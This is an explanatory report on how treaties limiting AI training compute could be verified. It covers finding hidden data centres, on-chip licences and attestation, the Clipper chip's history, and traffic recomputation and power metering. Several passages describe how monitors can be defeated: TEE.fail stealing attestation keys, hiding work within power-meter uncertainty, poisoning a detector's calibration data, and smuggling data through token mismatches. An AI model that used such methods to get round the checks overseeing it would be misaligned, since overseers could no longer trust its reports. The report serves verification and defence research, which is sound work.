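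| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

Electricity records can help find hidden data centres, because AI chips often run day and night while most businesses use less power after dark. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency miners also use power steadily. The United States has 137 known mining sites, some of them larger than most AI data centres. Worldwide, there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

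Concealment makes all this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Informers and intelligence agencies might find such a site before it finished a month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They found several secret nuclear plants, but some of those had gone unnoticed for years.

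The figure of 10 megawatts rests on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the test, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to judge. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

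The paper also does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, what legal or commercial obstacles they would face, or what should happen after they found a violation. It does note that satellites can search a country without its government's permission, while surveillance flights and electricity records generally require that country's cooperation.

The middle row of the table matters most for the draft treaties. In about a month, a site with 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. From above, such a site could look like the back of a hospital. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore depend on chip records and informers, though satellites could help to enforce a much higher threshold.

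## Rules enforced by the chip itself, from Clipper to AI accelerators

A government that knows where an AI chip is still doesn't know what the chip is computing. Engineers have therefore proposed on-chip mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip that report on its use or restrict it. For example, an AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, might run only with a current licence. The US government tried a similar idea on telephones in 1993 with its Clipper chip, but hardly anyone outside the government bought it. The chip encrypted a call and sent along a locked copy of the key, which police could unlock with a court order.

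### How Clipper let officials recover a key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, the 56-bit government cipher. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement, and that the government won AT&T over by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices.

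When two Clipper devices connected, they agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for that call, the session key. The chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip also sent a package called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

32-bit serial number + 80-bit locked session key + 16-bit checksum = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, a secret key unique to that chip. It then encrypted the whole package with a family key shared by every Clipper chip.

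Investigators who tapped a call would open the package with the family key and read the serial number. They would take that number and a court order to two agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department. Each held one share of the unit key, and neither share worked without the other. The combined shares unlocked the session key, which unlocked both sides of the conversation. This arrangement, known as key escrow, stopped a corrupt official from eavesdropping alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split gave no protection to a customer who distrusted that government.

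### Blaze's test of the checksum

The scheme worked only if every device sent a genuine package, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a package with a valid checksum. The receiving chip relied entirely on the checksum because it did not have the sender's unit key and could not verify that the locked session key was the right one.

The NSA gave Blaze a computer card containing a related chip, and in early 1994 he tested how the check worked. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a package of random bits passes about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze could try random packages on the chip until it accepted one. The user could then communicate with ordinary Clipper devices using strong encryption, and officials could recover nothing from the package. Blaze never had to open the chip, which its makers had protected against tampering.

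NIST accepted the finding but disputed its importance in a reply that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. It quoted Blaze's own remark that 28 minutes was too long to wait before a telephone call. NIST also explained why the checksum was so short. Communications engineers had objected to any checksum, then accepted one if the package stayed within 128 bits. The designers had meanwhile lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make the chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. At the same speed, the search would have taken about three and a half years against a 32-bit checksum, so a redesign could have fixed this flaw.

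NIST also pointed out that anyone avoiding a wiretap had easier options, such as using a different device or adding a second layer of encryption, and no redesign could have fixed that. A user could encrypt a message with PGP and then run it through Clipper. The chip would still send a valid package, because it could not distinguish encrypted data from any other data. Investigators would find the PGP layer only after obtaining both shares of the key and removing the Clipper layer. AI chips have a similar limitation, since a chip that multiplies numbers cannot detect what the results are for.

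### Why buyers and foreign governments refused it

Clipper was voluntary, and the government could not have imposed it on private buyers without a new law. The AT&T device cost more than $1,000, while encryption software was becoming almost free. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure telephone devices by early 1996, including versions without a Clipper chip. The Clipper-only model sold mainly to the US government. No other company released a full product.

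Foreign governments had reason to avoid the devices because the United States had announced that it could decrypt the calls. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that they would buy such devices for their own secure communications. The Clinton administration later proposed letting companies hold the keys, but this did not persuade its allies. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to support key escrow, although France was in favour. The European Commission rejected it outright that October.

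For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute. They conclude that the software industry's warning that it would lose foreign sales decided the outcome. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim. He thought the United States might have let a country such as Turkey hold the keys to products sold there. Another former NSA official gave more weight to court rulings and public anger. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to protect. But in all of these explanations, distrust of whoever held the keys did more damage than Blaze's discovery.

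### What an AI chip can already report

Current proposals for AI chips range from features already on sale to devices that nobody has built.

| Mechanism | What it would show or enforce | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure start-up | The chip runs only software its maker has signed | Standard on chips such as the H100 | Outside review of that software |
| Attestation | Which chip replied, and what software it was running | On sale to protect customers' data | Reliable claims about a whole training run |
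| Expiring licences | The chip stops after a set amount of use | A published design using common chip features | Months of software work; 2–4 years for stronger hardware |
| Limits on links | A group of chips cannot efficiently join a larger training run | Networking parts that need small changes | Inspectors to guard the links |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Detailed claims or rules, such as a cap on total FLOP | Some components | A tamper-proof case and new software, probably several years |

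Secure start-up protects a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions. Before running firmware, the chip checks it for the maker's digital signature. A counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip may load, so an owner cannot go back to a version with a known flaw. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, finds both features in Nvidia's public description of the H100.

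Attestation lets an outsider check the result. The outsider sends the chip a random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it along with a short code computed from its software. The outsider checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the maker has on record, and compares the code with that of the approved software. An old reply will not work because it contains the wrong random number. A correct reply proves that a particular chip was running particular software at that moment, but it gives no information about chips that were not checked.

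Cloud companies already sell this as a privacy feature. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the people running the computer. A hospital can ask for an attestation before it sends patient records to a rented machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, could not yet protect jobs that used several chips together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A claim about a large training run would have to combine reports from thousands of chips. Working out what a program does when its owner has tried to disguise it is a harder problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it as unsolved.

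### Licences that run out

Petrie's 2024 paper turns an earlier idea called offline licensing into a detailed design. A regulator signs a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It checks the regulator's signature, its own identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
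2. It permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It counts down as it works, and stops at zero until the owner supplies another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by e-mail and load them by hand. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

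Petrie estimated that engineers could write a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six, without changing the hardware. One practical limit is the memory for used licence numbers. The safest place to record them is in microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences, or about eight years with monthly ones. Longer licences save fuses, but the regulator has to wait longer for a chip to stop.

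Chips already sold would need new firmware, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, which would influence a cloud company much more than a smuggler. The maker can also undo its own restriction by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model. With a licensing scheme, a single faulty release could let the owner of any chip not yet running a later version escape the restriction.

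A regulator cannot tell from a licence how a chip used its allowance, since a week of weather forecasting uses as many cycles as a week of training. But with licensing, stolen chips eventually stop working, and the regulator can halt the rest in an emergency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends licensing and attestation to support export controls, and accepts that they would only reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a sensible aim against smugglers, but controls used to enforce a treaty would have to hold up against a government with its own chip engineers.

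### Limits on the links between chips

Training across many chips requires far more communication than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could send out text but could not efficiently exchange the updates that a larger training run needs.

Suppose the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. At about four bytes per token, it could carry 250,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a chatbot. An update to a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, would be 144 gigabytes and take 40 hours to send. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had added another cable, but would not need to see any code or data. This rule would restrict the linking of small machines into clusters, which is how buyers could get around the speed limit on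 exported computers and why that limit failed.

But better training methods would weaken the limit. If developers compressed the update a hundredfold, it would take 24 minutes to send, and some methods need to send updates only occasionally. A group of 128 H100s could also, by itself, reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the strictest draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, this would take about seven and a half months.

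### A second processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, is for devices they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each would add a separate guarantee processor to an AI chip or small group of chips. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, and a tamper-proof case would enclose both processors and their memory. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the study, which develops an idea by co-author David Dalrymple.

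Each guarantee processor would keep a record of its chip's work. Ten thousand of them could add up their records and release only a signed statement that a training run had used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival government would learn that the developer had kept to the limit, without seeing the model, the data or the exact total. This would solve much of the problem of exposed secrets, which ruled out many earlier inspections.

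The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size. Governments could change the rules through signed updates. These might be due every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. If someone broke into the case, sensors would trigger a self-destruct system that would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip for good. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

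Some of the parts already exist, including open designs for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several more limited starting points, such as adding hardware to existing chips, changing firmware, or having a server's network interface enforce the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a very high level of physical security will take several years, and note that no standard yet exists for tamper protection on AI chips.

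Even a perfect device could not always separate permitted uses from prohibited ones. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The processor could record the search, but the record would not show whether the user meant to repair the flaws or exploit them. A state that makes its own chips could also leave out the guarantee processor, so the scheme would still need a chip register and factory monitoring.

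### Attacks by someone who has the machine

In the autumn of 2025 researchers showed that someone with access to a server could cheaply defeat commercial trusted execution environments. Two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on server processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built the Battering RAM device for about $50. On 28 October researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider, and much of it was second-hand.

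All three attacks use a device placed between the processor and its memory. The memory is encrypted, but the same data always produces the same scrambled result, so an observer can compare encrypted values (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links such weaknesses to changes that chipmakers made when they moved these protections from personal computers to large servers. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

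TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The Intel keys included those that sign attestations. With such a key, an owner can sign a false statement that a machine is protected. TEE.fail did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, but Nvidia's protection works together with that of the server's main processor, and the paper showed that a stolen key could let someone run AI work with no protection at all. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) therefore counts all three chipmakers among those affected. The result is bad for any scheme that relies on today's attestations. It is weaker evidence against a licence meter inside the AI chip, which nobody has tested in this way.

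AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its protection was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. That is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, since a hacker in another country cannot attach anything to the server, and a large cloud company would lose its business if customers caught it doing so. Under a treaty, however, the likely cheat is the government or company that owns the building and so has physical access to the server.

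An owner can also take as long as it likes, ruin some chips for practice, and keep inspectors out while it works. Once it has copied a key, it can remove the equipment, so a later inspector might find nothing wrong. The eight H100s in a typical server cost about $250,000 in 2025, and $1,000 of equipment adds less than half a per cent.

Petrie answers that a cheater would need to repeat the work on thousands of chips, and delicate hardware attacks are hard to repeat reliably. This is a good argument if every chip has its own key and meter. It fails if a cheater can use one stolen key for many machines, so a verifier would have to watch for the same identity appearing in two places. FlexHEGs would address the attack more directly by putting the memory inside the case, where an intruder should trigger the sensors before reaching it. No one has yet shown that such a case would withstand an attack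 by a government laboratory.

### The H20 dispute

A chip that enforces limits on its owner still has to be acceptable to that owner. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator alleged "backdoor" risks, citing calls in Congress for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

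Nvidia denied the allegation, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that rejected back doors in general and cited Clipper as a warning. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the statement's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August, Chinese authorities also urged companies to avoid the H20.

Both sides of the American debate have overstated what the Chip Security Act would do about kill switches. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the bill provided for one. Early versions would have required officials to study further mechanisms, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which criticised the bill, noted that these could include a kill switch. The Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that it "explicitly forbids" such features, but the clause it cites only limits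 what the bill may be read as requiring, which is weaker than a ban.

Nvidia already has a working location tool. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said in November 2026 that company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the bill's tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing. Tracking is much milder than remote shutdown, but both can use the same signing key and protected firmware. A Chinese customer who knows that a chip can be tracked would reasonably wonder whether it can also be shut down remotely.

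Despite this suspicion, Chinese companies later sought American licences for 3.4 million AI chips. Many were therefore willing to run their businesses on them, but that does not show that the Chinese government would accept reports from American-designed chips as proof of American compliance. The Clipper case suggests it would not if only Americans had designed the chips, made the rules and held the keys.

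### Who signs the rules

One remedy is to share control. Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, and Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states approve changes to a flexHEG's rules. Either arrangement would improve on Clipper, whose two key-holders both answered to the same president.

Sharing control of licences is awkward, though, when there are only two rivals. If a licence needs both an American and a Chinese signature, either government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips for any use. A larger group voting by majority would avoid both problems, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted. The devices could instead report violations without stopping chips. That would remove the authorised kill switch, but each side would still have to make sure there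 was no hidden one.

### Open designs, samples and shared factories

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design so that experts in every country can examine it. The Clipper chip shows the problem with keeping a design secret. In 1993 the government let a few outside experts with security clearances study the chip's secret Skipjack cipher, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. Their report did little to reassure critics, and the weakness Blaze found the following year was in the chip's law enforcement access field rather than in the cipher. Publication also helps attackers, but a government's experts would probably find many of the flaws anyway once they had the chip.

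Even if a chip's design is published, inspectors need to check that the chips in servers match it. They could cut open a random sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the plans. If the factory had put a back door in every chip, one sample would be enough, provided the examiners recognised the back door. If only 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would need about 300 samples, as in the search for missing chips, but here they would destroy every chip they sampled. If the chips were H100s, those 300 would be worth about $9 million at 2025 prices. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, inspectors would need some 30,000 samples, worth more than $900 million.

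Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a back door in a whole product line, but a poor one against a few special chips meant for a particular data centre. Baker and colleagues also list how to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an open research problem. Sampling at the factory also cannot detect changes that an owner later makes to other chips.

Joint manufacture would let both sides watch the chips being made. Petrie and colleagues propose separating the production of key components from other work and putting it under international oversight. The observers would have to watch the secret keys being loaded as closely as they watch the circuits being made, because anyone who kept a copy of the keys could forge a chip's reports. One contractor, Mykotronx, programmed all the Clipper chips, so anyone who copied the keys there could have bypassed both escrow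 agencies. Sharing a factory for the AI chips themselves would require the United States to reverse its current restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making. A plant that made only guarantee processors might be easier to agree on, since they are simpler.

All of this would be more manageable with fewer machines. Petrie and colleagues point out that even a few prototypes that both sides trusted could be useful for testing each other's models. For the millions of chips already in use, they suggest starting with locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical inspection can often stand in for technology that is not ready. However, physical inspection would also put foreign inspectors back inside data centres, which rules enforced by the chip were supposed to make unnecessary.

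## Checking from outside what a data centre computes

An inspector walking through a data centre sees the same racks and cables whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a banned one, because the difference is in the software and data. Drug companies resisted bioweapons inspections because they feared losing trade secrets, and an AI developer could lose more if someone copied its model weights. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check an operator's declarations about its computing without reading the weights or customers' data.

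### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined a register of chips with records of what each chip had done. The scheme has three steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's own storage. It also saves a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
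2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one. They then rerun parts of the training to see whether it leads to the recorded weights.

The snapshots have to come at random times, or the operator could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit thinks it plausible, though unproven, that a cheating developer could not fake a harmless training history that ends in exactly the same weights. From a genuine transcript, inspectors could work out the total compute and the kind of data used. The two sides would do the rerun together on protected machines, so that inspectors never held the weights.

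The first step relies on the chip, which its owner can attack. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage, so inspectors should examine the chips as well as the logs. They could inspect the chips on site or at a neutral location, after the operator had removed the storage. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 weakens this argument, because a cheat could use it to copy a key and then remove the equipment.

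### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of chips, as in the search for missing chips. If an operator with 100,000 chips uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one misused chip. Those 1,000 chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level set by the strictest draft ban, so inspectors would usually catch a run of that size with this sample.

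The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips, choose from it at random, and reach the chosen chips before the operator can swap or clean them. It also assumes that every misused chip holds evidence inspectors would recognise. Snapshots only partly meet this condition. A chip that takes one every ten days on average has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month, so inspectors need about 314 chips instead of 300. With one snapshot every hundred days, the chance falls to 26% and inspectors need about 1,150 chips.

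Shavit estimated the work for a worldwide system with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching smaller runs takes many more inspections. With ten million H100s, Shavit estimated about 6,000 inspections a year for a run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP and 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

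AI chips can also run climate models, which have no training transcript, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Until somebody finds one, operators would have to exempt some of their chips from the scheme.

### Recording traffic without reading it

Newer designs try not to rely on the operator's chips at all. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one built around network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the same working draft, explains that a passive splitter diverts part of the light in an optical fibre to a recording device. The splitter contains no software, so both governments can take one apart and check that it does nothing else.

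The recording device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting government. The operator keeps the traffic but cannot later substitute other data, because the hashes would no longer match. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers on its own site. These computers release only an answer in an agreed form. Each government supplies some of the processors, which check one another's results, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

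Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to install. False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost, because a random memory error produces a mismatch that looks just like cheating. If governments excuse such errors, a cheat can pass off violations as errors, but if they treat every error as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical faults, and agreeing beforehand how an investigation would proceed, though the draft doesn't specify that procedure.

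*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. This would make it hard to get the results of a hidden computation out, though it would not stop the computation itself. Extra taps on the cables between chips could record the data that training uses. The paper does not try to solve physical security, so guards or cameras would still have to make sure that nobody had installed a secret transmitter.

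### Running the work again

Recorded traffic shows what went into a model and what came out. Inspectors can check whether the declared model produced that output by rerunning part of the work on a machine they trust, a method called recomputation.

Running a model twice on the same prompt often gives different answers, even when the operator is honest. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A busy AI server changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference in the totals can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In one test, a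 large model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most likely word every time.

Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from a smaller model this way, but that its first version cut the server's output by about 61.5%. This loss seems to be shrinking. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that guarantees identical results and performs about as well as ordinary ones when most of the work is writing text. However, exact matching works only if both sides use the same hardware and software.

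Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, accept small differences and measure them instead. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total, and the noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the inspector has the seed, the inspector's machine can add exactly the same noise. It then calculates, for each token,

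difference = inspector's highest total − inspector's total for the token the operator reported

An honest server usually scores zero because more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Rounding accounts for the remaining small gaps. A different model produces more and larger gaps. The method could tell a model from a compressed copy with 4-bit weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the inspector's machine can process the finished answer all at once.

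The remaining mismatches leave some room for a hidden message. If about 2% of tokens can vary between two or three choices, a cheater could hide a few kilobytes in every million tokens, which is enough to smuggle out a cryptographic key but far too little for a model's weights.

Recomputation still puts the model on a machine that inspectors trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing else about it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system for a model with 13 billion weights that would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, after 23 days of preparation. Proving only a random sample of tokens would take less time, and researchers have been making the proofs faster.

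Training is harder to rerun than question answering because errors can build up over many steps. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems that developers have tuned for speed. Its method instead compares the updates to the weights and allows for differences that arise in honest training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) mentions software called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the same chips as the operator.

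### What else the machines did

A successful rerun shows that the declared work could have produced the declared result, but the chips might also have done other work. Power meters could help rule that out, because every operation uses energy and an operator cannot tamper with a meter it doesn't control.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing a cheat could hide from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format and even with the numbers being multiplied. A cheat can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the saving on hidden work:

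hidden operations ≤ (*s* × declared operations + *v*) ÷ *c*

Here *s* is the gap between the highest and lowest energy a declared operation might need, *v* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *c* is the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

Measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to evade power metering could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. When the inspector could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 0.059. If that held for a site with 100,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in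 about two days, but 10²⁶ would take more than six months. Power accounting is therefore much more useful for enforcing a high compute threshold than a low one.

A finer measurement, of the current supplied to a single chip, can show what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one H200 and built a detector from readings of declared work, with no examples of AI training. The detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

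Kimpson also reports that slipping 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector raised no alarms on honest work either, so nothing revealed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known examples of training. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and it did not test disguises adapted to beat the detector.

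Inspectors could also make the operator erase everything in memory and reload only approved files. A long training run depends on its saved progress, which regular wipes would destroy unless the operator could copy it elsewhere first. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering firm's test of this method. The inspector sends a seed, which the machine uses to fill its memory with calculated values. The inspector then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. The processor in the test could do about 40,900 calculations in that time, too few to rebuild a missing value, which would take at least 65,536. A prompt, correct reply therefore shows that the value was in memory, taking up space that a secret file would have needed.

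Scaling up from its H200 tests, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. A daily wipe would therefore take up about 3% of the machine's time if the disks were left out, and would be impossible if they were included. Keeping disks outside the racks might solve this. The firm corrected its first published times because they left out part of the security requirement. The wipe will also miss some memory, such as the part that holds the drivers.

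### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with older ones in six layers. They consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs or attestations of the chip's work | Owners and suppliers may subvert them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
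| Power meters and other sensors | A total that the declared work must account for | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without permission | Outsiders find it hard to verify |

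They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. For the first three layers this is a research goal, and they expect that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The last three are available now and can also reveal undeclared sites, which no meter in a declared data centre can do. Defectors exposed most of the Soviet bioweapons programme, but only many years after it began.

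### Which agreements could be verified, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute a capability needs, that armed forces and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover this work too.

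| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
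| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

None of the agreements considered verifiable today limits what a country may compute. Verifying rules for data centres would require special monitoring hardware on site and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the evidence privately. Limits on weapons are rated hard to verify because the devices move around and armies keep their workings secret. The forecast for data centres is more credible because its assumptions are pessimistic, but it depends on a sustained effort that had reached only small pilots in 2026.

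### The pilots of 2026

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Its memory-wiping times are public, and Kimpson ran the current-probe experiment on a chip that Amodo hosts, but Amodo does not seem to have published results from the recomputation pilot by early December.

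Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher test. The start-up is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The system has to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, will then try to forge attestations, falsify power readings and open hidden network routes. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes.

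The project is due to last 18 months, and no red-team findings appear to be public yet. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. On a site with 100,000 chips, an error that large could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid Computing says that its system is not ready for a treaty, that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot check undeclared machines. It also cites Amodo, which rates the field's work on securing recomputation servers and checking installed taps as "not on track" and reports that red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

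### Which claims are closest to checkable

Operators can come closer to proving that a particular answer came from a particular model than to proving anything else about what they compute. DiFR works on existing chips without slowing the server. Attestation offers separate evidence, at least where the owner is not the suspect. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls this kind of check technically tractable with current methods. Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for it, since it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model.

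The claim that a cluster runs only an approved model is stronger, because it rules out all other computation. Inspectors would need to tap every outside connection, sample the recorded traffic, and use power readings or memory wipes to limit any remaining hidden work. Each part exists as a design or a small experiment, but nobody has shown them working together against a determined attacker. Even if the claim were true, the approved model could be generating training data for a new model at another site, as DeepSeek's R1 did for smaller models.

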